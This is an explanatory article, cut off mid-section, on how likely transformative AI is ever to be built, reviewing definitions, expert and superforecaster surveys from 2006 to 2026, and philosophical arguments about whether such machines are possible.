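# The probability that transformative AI is ever built: the published estimates, why they cluster, and whether they are too low

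## What the question asks: definitions, deadlines and conditions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most published forecasts about it, and about closely related kinds of AI, concern when it will arrive. Forecasters have given much less attention to the separate question of how likely it is to arrive at all.

The probability that transformative AI is ever built matters because any estimate of the good or harm it would do has to be multiplied by that probability. For example, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts how likely an existential catastrophe would be if a machine able to do most human jobs is one day built. The average answer was 18%, which becomes about 14% for someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that such a machine will ever exist.

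### Transformative AI, AGI and HLMI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Karnofsky was setting priorities for the funder Open Philanthropy, and he wanted a category based on impact, whatever the machine's inner workings or resemblance to a human mind. His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. His detailed definition accepts any of these:

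- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 (or more than half of world wages)
- an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, attributed the error to the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

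The threshold is high but imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has spelled out what it would take for advances in AI to produce change "comparable to" the industrial revolution. One alternative is to use a growth figure. In a survey after its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute counted transformative AI as present if world output in any year rises more than 15% above its previous peak.

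A probability of 15% growth is a poor stand-in for a probability of transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense. He meant "transformative" to be mostly an easier standard to meet than human-level AI, since nearly any human-level system would qualify and some narrower systems would too. The XPT's superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions) treated 15% growth as a much harder standard. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave it a 3.8% chance by 2070, against 13% for cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound transformation.

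Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI that does nearly all cognitive or economically valuable tasks as well as people do, but exact definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on its repeated expert survey LEAP, uses a far more demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

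Definitions of AGI differ so much that people can disagree about whether it already exists. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that he believed the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, qualified as AGI. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions (Expansión, *La AGI ha llegado*, 2026). In a small online Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, 22.3% said that AGI exists and 3.9% said that nobody can build it (Playtech, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 2026). For the first group, the probability that AGI is ever built is already 100%. These views don't settle whether transformative AI will be built, because the world has not yet gone through a change on the scale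 of the Industrial Revolution.

Survey researchers use the term HLMI, but its meaning has changed over time. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. For their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom changed the phrase to "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later conceded that they should probably have said what "most" meant. Later surveys set a much higher bar. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption".

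Even within one survey, phrasing can shift the forecast by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest survey by the research group AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, but not until 2098 for automating every occupation. The researchers are not sure why the gap is so wide.

A system can meet one definition and fail another, as an example from Karnofsky shows. Suppose an AI reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments, and technological progress then speeds up as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Suppose the AI is also useless at nursing, teaching, selling and most other paid work. It would be transformative AI, but not AGI or HLMI under any of the definitions above.

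A machine could also count as HLMI without transforming anything, if it could do every job but governments forbade anyone to use it. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, separates three stages: the capability exists, organisations put it to use, and society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, the productivity gains came two to four decades after adoption. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

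### Possible, by a given year, or ever

People often run together three questions about transformative AI:

1. Is it possible, in the sense that people could build it given enough time and effort?
2. Will anyone build it by a stated year, such as 2070 or 2100?
3. Will anyone ever build it?

An answer to the dated question is a dated probability, and an answer to the last is a lifetime probability. Nobody can build an impossible machine, and anything that exists by 2070 exists at some time, so the three answers must stand in a fixed order:

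$$P(\text{built by 2070}) \le P(\text{ever built}) \le P(\text{possible})$$

The probability that transformative AI is built by a given date is a lower bound on the probability that it is ever built, but how much higher the second probability is can't be inferred from it. A forecaster who gives 30% by 2070 may think transformative AI is nearly certain to be built eventually, or may think it is very unlikely to be built after 2070 if it hasn't been built by then.

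All of these are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief, because nobody can rerun history and count how often transformative AI gets built. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for instance, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The remaining 25% covers both "later than 2045" and "never", and readers can't tell from these figures how he would divide it.

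Sandberg and Bostrom's form asked for the years by which human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing, and respondents could write "never" for any of them. Somebody who names a year for 50% and writes "never" for 90% implies that the probability of the machine ever being built is between 50% and 90%. Three of the 35 respondents gave answers that implied this, and two gave answers that implied the machine is impossible. A respondent who writes "never" for 90% may still think the machine is more likely than not to be built, though the answer is easy to misread as a claim that it is impossible.

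Medians and yearly rates also recur in this literature. A median is the middle value, with half of the answers below it and half above. Researchers prefer it to the average here because a few extreme answers can shift an average a lot. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the average was 2081, on a form that accepted any year up to 5000. Forecasters also use "median year" for the year by which one person's probability reaches 50%. A yearly rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A constant rate of 2%, for example, gives about a 64% chance over fifty years.

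A median year can mislead when it is conditional on the event happening. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this happens if it does. The median expert gave 80%, and a median year of 2050. A forecaster who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%). That forecaster would reach 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a wrong summary of this view.

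### The no-disruption condition

Many of the best-known survey figures assume that no catastrophe or major disruption interrupts progress, but people tend to leave out this condition when they quote them. Sandberg and Bostrom asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* kept that wording.

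The condition has a sensible purpose. A computer scientist may have useful views on how hard the technical problem is and none worth collecting on the risk of nuclear war. But an answer given under it is not an unconditional forecast. To get one, a forecaster has to put the disruptions back in:

$$P(\text{built}) = P(\text{built} \mid \text{no disruption}) \times P(\text{no disruption}) + P(\text{built} \mid \text{disruption}) \times P(\text{disruption})$$

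As a hypothetical example, suppose someone sees a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if science continues undisturbed, a 20% chance that something badly disrupts science first, and a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if that happens. Their unconditional probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 80%. The correction depends on how likely a disruption is and how much it would lower the chance of transformative AI, and the surveys collected neither number.

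The two wordings also exclude different things. The 2011 version rules out only catastrophes that stop progress, so a respondent who expects a permanent worldwide ban on AI should still give a lower estimate. Under the later wording, it is unclear whether a ban counts as a "major negative disruption" of science. Presumably some respondents assumed there would be no ban and others did not, but their answers don't show who did. Under either wording, a "never" mostly reflects doubt about whether the machine is possible and carries little information about wars or pandemics.

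### Two factors

The lifetime probability splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{ever built}) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{not permanently prevented first} \mid \text{possible})$$

This is true by definition if, and only if, "permanent prevention" covers every way in which a possible machine never gets built. Those ways include human extinction, a ban that nobody ever lifts, a stagnation from which science never recovers, and a civilisation that never bothers to build the machine.

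The split is useful because the two factors call for different evidence. Physics, neuroscience, computer science and the philosophy of mind bear on whether the machine is possible, but whether something permanently prevents it from being built depends on catastrophes, politics and economics, so arguments about computation have no bearing on that second factor.

The split also makes middling estimates easier to question. Suppose someone puts the lifetime probability at 50% and is 95% sure that transformative AI is possible. The prevention factor must then be about 53%, which implies a 47% chance that the world permanently loses the ability or the will to build something it could have built. Someone who doesn't believe that has to change one of the other two numbers. Dividing the doubt evenly between the two factors still leaves a lot in each, since both would have to be about 71% to give a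 product of 50%.

The formula has no term for delay, which lowers the probability of AGI by a given date but does not directly change the probability that it is ever built. If a setback shifted Alexander's whole schedule back by eleven years, his probability for 2045 would drop from 75% to 50%, the figure he now gives for 2034, but the chance that AGI ever arrives would stay the same. Delay can still lower that chance indirectly, because a longer wait leaves more time for something to permanently prevent AGI. A careful forecaster would include that added risk in the prevention factor.

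The same event can delay transformative AI or permanently prevent it, depending on what follows. A war that destroys the world's chip factories is a delay if people rebuild them and permanent prevention if they never can. A treaty that bans transformative AI for two hundred years could bring every forecast for 2100 close to zero, but it would still be only a delay if somebody builds the technology after the treaty lapses.

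## The published probabilities and where they bunch

Groups of forecasters tend to put the probability of advanced AI by 2100 between 75% and 87%. A forecasting tournament in 2022, a small forecasting group in 2023 and a large expert panel in 2026 all gave figures in that range. Because these estimates stop at 2100, their agreement isn't a consensus on whether such AI will ever exist. Very few researchers have asked the question without a deadline, and most of those who did asked it more than ten years ago.

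### Early polls with a "never" option

The most sceptical result comes from a poll at AI@50, a conference held at Dartmouth College in 2006, fifty years after the workshop there that gave the field its name. The participants included many prominent AI researchers, among them every living member of the original workshop. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later published a selection. One question was about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 (41%) chose "never", another 50 chose "more than 50 years", and 23 chose something sooner.

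Some of those 50 sceptics may have objected mainly to the word "every". On the same day, 19 of 89 people (21%) said we will never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 15 of 110 (14%) said the same about the brain's architecture. The comparison is rough, because different numbers of people answered each question and understanding the brain is only one route to AI. Still, it suggests that a good part of the 41% came from the wording, which closely follows the founding conjecture of the 1956 workshop.

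Ten years later Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the Fellows of AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers. He asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", which he defined in Bostrom's words as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of the 193 Fellows answered. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence requires much greater capability than transformative AI does, so some who chose "never" may well have expected transformative AI.

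The 59% and 75% in these results are shares of people, not probabilities. A Fellow who thought superintelligence was 51% likely to arrive after 2041 would presumably have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who was certain of it. The 60 Fellows who didn't choose "never" could all have been nearly sure that superintelligence would arrive, or all close to undecided. The 75% in Etzioni's poll therefore isn't comparable to the 75% probability that superforecasters gave in 2022.

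### What the "never" boxes imply

The survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012–13 is more useful, because respondents filled in the same kind of form as Sandberg and Bostrom's, with a year or "never" for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI (here, a machine able to do most human professions). Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses from about 550 people:

- 72 from participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence
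- 43 from participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI
- 29 from the 100 most cited authors in AI
- 26 from members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence

A few people belonged to more than one group, and their answers count once for each.

Two responses (1.2%) had "never" at the 10% mark, seven (4.1%) at the 50% mark and 28 (16.5%) at the 90% mark. If respondents meant "never" literally, ticked it at the higher marks whenever they ticked it at a lower one, and otherwise named a year, the responses divide like this:

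| Lifetime probability of HLMI | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 2 | 1% |
| From 10% to below 50% | 5 | 3% |
| From 50% to below 90% | 21 | 12% |
| 90% or more | 142 | 84% |

About five in six responses therefore put the lifetime probability at 90% or more, assuming no major disruption to science. The counts also set limits on the average. Giving every response the lowest value in its band yields

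$$\frac{142 \times 0.9 + 21 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0}{170} \approx 0.82$$

and giving every response the highest value yields about 0.96. The average lifetime probability in this survey must then be somewhere between 82% and 96%.

A literal reading of the ticked boxes is not fully reliable. In an earlier question about which research approaches might lead to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents (about 30 people) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Anyone who meant that should also have ticked "never" at the 10% mark, but only two did. Perhaps some respondents misread the option, or took it to mean that no single method would be enough. Either way, people answered at least one of the two questions carelessly.

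Sceptics may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to check whether they were more sceptical than those who had. Only three responded, and their answers showed no clear lean towards later dates, but that is too small a sample to settle the matter. The largest of the four groups surveyed came from conferences devoted to building AGI, where few people are likely to think it can't be done.

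The boxes have also had little influence on how people quote the survey. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so the average year for a 90% chance, 2183, covers only the respondents who gave a year.

### Forecasts for 2100

In the XPT, the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2100 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports a median of 74.8% among superforecasters, 85% among all experts and 87% among experts on AI. The samples were small, with around 30 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts of all kinds and five AI experts. The spread of the superforecasters' answers, measured by standard deviation, fell by 42% over the tournament. The spread among the five AI experts roughly tripled, so their 87% is the median of increasingly divergent forecasts. All of the forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022,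 a month before the release of ChatGPT.

Forecasters in the same tournament gave higher probabilities when asked for a date. They gave a range of years for the arrival of "advanced AI", which had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to unmask it, along with three other tests of skill. The median AI expert's 90% range ended in 2100 and the median superforecaster's in 2120, implying a 95% chance of arrival by those years. The tests are arguably easier to pass than whatever would convince Bostrom. People are also less likely to answer "never" when a question begins "When will", so these figures are weaker evidence that advanced AI will arrive than they appear.

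*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Samotsvety, January 2023) reports estimates from eight members of a forecasting group with a strong record on short-range questions. They estimated the chance of a system that could pass for a human, even when judges tried to expose it and the human it was imitating had better general knowledge than 95% of people and could consult experts. Their average was 81% by 2100, up from 73% in the group's previous published estimate, and individual answers ranged from 67% to 93%. Their forecasts allowed for disruptions. The one for 2030, for example, included the risk of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

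Samotsvety's forecasts are unusual because they also give some indication of the probability that AGI is ever built. Six members named a year by which they thought AGI would have a 90% chance of existing, ranging from 2075 to 2250. The other two named no year and explained in footnotes that they put the probability of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, because a catastrophe might permanently rule it out. One member gave AGI only a 67% chance by 2100 but a 90% chance by 2250, so a modest probability for 2100 is compatible with a high one in the long run.

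The calculation used for the "never" boxes also works for these answers. If each member's probability that AGI is ever built is as low as their answers permit, the average is 88%, and if each is as high as possible, the average is about 98%. Samotsvety's members gave an average probability of 19% to AGI not being built by 2100. Of that, 7 to 17 percentage points are for AGI being built after 2100, and 2 to 12 points are for it never being built.

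The newest figure for 2100 is 80%, which both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave in LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Participants forecast whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, defined as a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the Institute's summary defines AGI differently, as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

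The panel decides by majority vote, so an answer of 80% combines a forecast about technology with a forecast about the vote. A panelist might be 90% sure that a qualifying system will exist before 2100 and think there is an 89% chance that most of the panel will then agree that it qualifies. That panelist would answer 80%. The vote could instead raise the answer above the panelist's forecast for the technology, if the panel is likely to declare AGI before the criteria are fully met.

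An earlier LEAP question had a worse version of this problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that panelists were estimating what percentage of the 2030 panel would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. An answer of 30% is therefore a prediction about how the panel will split, and should not be reported as a 30% chance of rapid progress. The LEAP team changed the wording of its document but maintained that the major findings stood. The AGI question doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for a probability.

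LEAP also has a question about impact, which is closer to what "transformative" means. Panelists rated how important AI will be in 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Electricity is an example of level 8, agriculture of level 9 and the rise of humans of level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, so they saw about a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Superforecasters gave the two levels a combined chance of about 32%.

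The chance of AGI by roughly the same date was lower. Assuming that the panel will declare AGI before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039. Multiplying that by the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 gives about 20%. Comparing an average with a product of medians is rough, but the lower figure for AGI fits Karnofsky's expectation that AI could transform the world without matching people at everything. The published results don't include an estimate of AI's impact by 2100, so the panel's 80% is a forecast only about AGI.

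### Forecasts for 2070

A separate group of estimates grew out of one report about the dangers of AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

- **advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion
- **agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world
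- **strategic awareness:** those models are good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve

Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it will be possible and financially feasible to develop such systems before 2070. The estimate covers whether they could be built, not whether anyone will build them. He spent little time on the number. One of the data points he listed was a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on comparisons with the human brain, which gave a probability of more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070.

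Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the same claim. Their median was 70%, close to Carlsmith's figure, but the answers ranged from 10% (the philosopher David Wallace) to more than 99% (an anonymous reviewer). Four reviewers gave 55% or less, and three gave 85% or more. The reviewer who gave the highest answer may have meant "more than 0.99%", which would lower the median to 65%.

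The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same claim to 21 superforecasters, ten of whom were also AI experts. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how the company collected the forecasts. Working alone in September 2022, the superforecasters gave a median forecast of 67.5%. Five were at 20% or below, seven were at 85% or above, and nobody was between 35% and 60%. The group was split between a confident majority and a doubtful minority, which the median alone doesn't show.

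The superforecasters then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined in, and by May 2023 the median had risen to 80%. But the median for AGI, which was defined separately, was only 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Carlsmith accepted that 80% and 40% are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he doubted that the thresholds differ enough to justify so large a gap.

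### How far the figures agree

The table sets these estimates side by side. Percentages in the last column are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Source and year | Who answered | What they forecast | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 (in Müller and Bostrom) | 123 conference participants | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | None | None stated | 41% of people chose "never" |
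| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four expert groups | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical human | None | No major disruption to science | 84% of responses imply a probability of 90% or more |
| Etzioni, 2016 (in AI Impacts) | 80 AAAI Fellows | Superintelligence | None | None stated | 25% of people chose "never" |
| XPT, 2022 (in Hadshar) | 27–32 superforecasters | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2100 | None | 75% |
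| XPT, 2022 | 12–15 experts of all kinds | Same | 2100 | None | 85% |
| XPT, 2022 | 5 AI experts | Same | 2100 | None | 87% |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 8 forecasters | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2100 | None | 81% (average) |
| LEAP, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Experts; superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Before 2100 | None | 80%; 80% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | The author | APS systems are possible and affordable | Before 2070 | None | 65% (one person) |
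| Carlsmith's reviewers | 12 reviewers | Same | By 2070 | None | 70% |
| Good Judgment, 2023 (in Carlsmith) | Superforecasters | Same | By 2070 | None | 80% |
| Good Judgment, 2023 | Superforecasters | AGI | By 2070; by 2100 | None | 40%; 60% |

The forecasts bunch most clearly for AGI by 2100, where most groups give around 80%. The XPT, Samotsvety and LEAP figures differ by at most 12 percentage points, although the forecasters worked years apart and used different definitions. In Good Judgment's careful exercise, forecasters much like the XPT's superforecasters gave only 60%. The XPT's own forecasters also gave much lower figures for AGI in a follow-up survey.

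It is unclear why the different definitions made so little difference to the estimates for 2100. People may expect AI that can pass a demanding Turing test to be followed within a decade or two by AI that can do every office job, in which case the choice of definition would hardly affect an estimate for so distant a date. Or they may say 80% when they think something is likely but don't want to sound certain. The estimates for 2070 count slightly against the second explanation, because they varied a great deal with the definition. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 80% for APS systems by that date and 40% for AGI.

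LEAP's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. Together these imply a 60% chance of AGI by 2065, well above the 40% chance by 2070 that Good Judgment's superforecasters gave in 2023, even though LEAP's definition is strict. The three years between the surveys probably explain more of the difference than the change of respondents, because LEAP's own superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median year than its experts did.

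These sources also shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had read or skimmed Carlsmith's report and discussed it over several weeks before giving their figures. Eli Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report, and Samotsvety thanked him for contributing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that Samotsvety's members are selected for their interest in AI, and that superforecasters earned their reputations on near-term events, which may be a poor guide to their skill at forecasting something radically new decades ahead.

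Estimates for nearer deadlines are lower, as they should be. Good Judgment's superforecasters put AGI at 12% by 2043. One published estimate for transformative AGI by the same year, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of many separate steps, is as low as 0.4%. Neither figure is much help in estimating the probability by 2100, let alone the probability that AGI is ever built.

The few estimates of the probability that transformative AI is ever built suggest it is above 80%. Müller and Bostrom's boxes, read literally, give an average of 82% to 96% if nothing disrupts science, and Samotsvety's answers give 88% to 98% with disruptions included. Among the forecasts since 2020, only Samotsvety's cover the time after the deadline, and just two of its eight members explicitly estimated the chance that AGI will ever exist. The XPT and LEAP medians leave 13% to 25% for later arrival or none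 at all, and nobody asked the forecasters how they would divide that between the two.

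## Whether such a machine is possible

The first factor in the lifetime probability is the chance that people could build transformative AI, given enough time and effort. The main reason to think they could is that human brains already do the scientific and economic work that would make a machine transformative. If brains follow physical laws, it is hard to see why a machine could not do the same work.

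### The emulation and evolutionary arguments

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this thought into two formal arguments. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and he measures intelligence only by behaviour. His emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
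3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. In the first premise, a "machine" is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. Chalmers supports the second premise with the claim that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and with the steady progress in understanding biological machines. The third premise is close to true by definition, because he counts something as an emulation only if it is detailed enough to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

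The second premise is the most open to doubt. Simulating every particle in a brain is far beyond any computer anyone knows how to build. In practice the argument depends on a coarser simulation being good enough, perhaps one at the level of neurons, and neuroscientists don't yet know how coarse it could be.

The evolutionary argument avoids that problem because it doesn't require anyone to copy a brain:

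1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so engineers, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Chalmers admits that an opponent could reply that evolution needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. The fact that humans evolved doesn't rule out luck. Even if intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders about it will live on one of those planets. Human evolution does show that matter can be arranged so that it thinks, which is most of what the first factor requires.

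Neither argument shows that transformative AI is possible. Chalmers separates speed from intelligence, so an emulation that took a year to do a minute's thinking would count as AI in his sense without changing the world. The brain offers some reassurance, since it runs on roughly 20 watts, which shows that physics permits human-level thought with very little energy. Transformative AI also doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence, as Karnofsky's example of an AI scientist shows.

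Both conclusions include the words "absent defeaters". A defeater, for Chalmers, is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. He sorts defeaters into two groups:

- **situational defeaters:** disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources, such as energy or money
- **motivational defeaters:** people don't want to build AI, or some people actively prevent others from building it

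Chalmers thought motivational defeaters more likely. Defeaters mostly belong to the second factor of the lifetime probability, but resource shortages are a borderline case. Chalmers notes that one could say a shortage prevented people from using their capacity to build AI, or that they never had the capacity. A forecaster can count shortages in either factor, but not both.

Chalmers was less confident about when AI would arrive than about whether it was possible. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. He thought the long run of failed predictions in AI should make people revise their views significantly, but judged that the balance of considerations "distinctly favors" AI being possible eventually.

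### From possible to obtained

A technology can be possible without anyone ever developing it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as knowledge and instruments improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough.

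Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false, and they correspond to the two factors of the lifetime probability. First, a technology could be consistent with physical law but too difficult for people ever to develop, even with indefinite effort. If transformative AI is like that, it is impossible in the sense that matters here. Second, people could be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. That would lower the second factor.

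The conjecture is hard to test, since any missing technology might just need more time. Bostrom allows that someone might find it plausible without thinking it strictly true, and he states a weaker version that covers most important capabilities rather than all of them. Even the strong version doesn't imply that people will use the capabilities they obtain. So it supports the claim that somebody will eventually be able to build transformative AI if science continues, but not the claim that the world will be transformed.

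### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that machines can't match human minds starts from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with mechanical rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas applied this to minds in 1961. Suppose somebody claims that a machine has all the mathematical abilities of a human mathematician. The machine's output corresponds to a formal system, and Gödel's method yields a statement the system can't prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true, so she can do something the machine can't. Lucas thought this argument worked against any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought.

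The argument is weakest in assuming that the mathematician knows the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, and a machine can normally prove that conditional too. To do better than the machine, she has to know that the system is consistent, and it is doubtful that she could know this about a system that describes her own mathematical thinking, with all its complexity and mistakes. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman were among those who worried about assuming that human reasoning is infallible.

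Chalmers has a different reply, which works even if Penrose is right about computers. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could try to build a device that uses the same processes, which would be artificial even though it wouldn't be an ordinary computer.

Lucas and Penrose's argument is even weaker against transformative AI, because none of the work that would transform the world obviously depends on seeing the truth of Gödel's unprovable statements. A machine could design drugs and power stations without that ability. If sound, the argument shows at most that an ordinary computer can't copy everything a human mathematician does.

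### Tacit skill, minds and souls

Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, objected to researchers' attempts in his time to build AI by writing down facts and rules for a program to follow. He argued that much human skill is tacit: an experienced driver or chess player responds to a situation without consulting rules, and usually couldn't state any that would reproduce the skill.

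This was a good objection to programming intelligence by hand. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works through processes below the level of symbols and rules, as artificial neural networks do. A neural network acquires its skills by adjusting many numerical connections in response to examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Dreyfus's objection therefore rules out one method of building transformative AI, but not the one most developers now use.

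John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, about whether a system that behaved exactly like a person would really understand anything or have a mind. The answer matters a great deal for how people should treat such a system, but it does not affect the probability of transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world. A machine that cured most diseases would be just as transformative if it had no conscious experience.

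Chalmers thought the most important remaining objection was that the brain isn't wholly mechanical. If something nonphysical affects what the brain does, and nobody can emulate it or create it artificially, human-level AI may be impossible. He saw little evidence for this and some reason to think that even a nonphysical influence could be emulated, though he didn't consider the question entirely settled. The objection would also rule out transformative AI only if the kinds of work that could transform the world required the nonphysical part.

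### The brain as a complex system

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more recent case for impossibility in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that AGI, which they take to be AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their reasoning in steps. The main ones are:

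1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
3. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

In the technical sense of "complex" used here, averaging a complex system's behaviour over time and space loses information, and what the system does next depends on more than the last step or two of its history. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no predictive model can fit data from such a system. They apply this to language too, arguing that nobody can collect adequate training material because there is no stable distribution of conversations to sample from.

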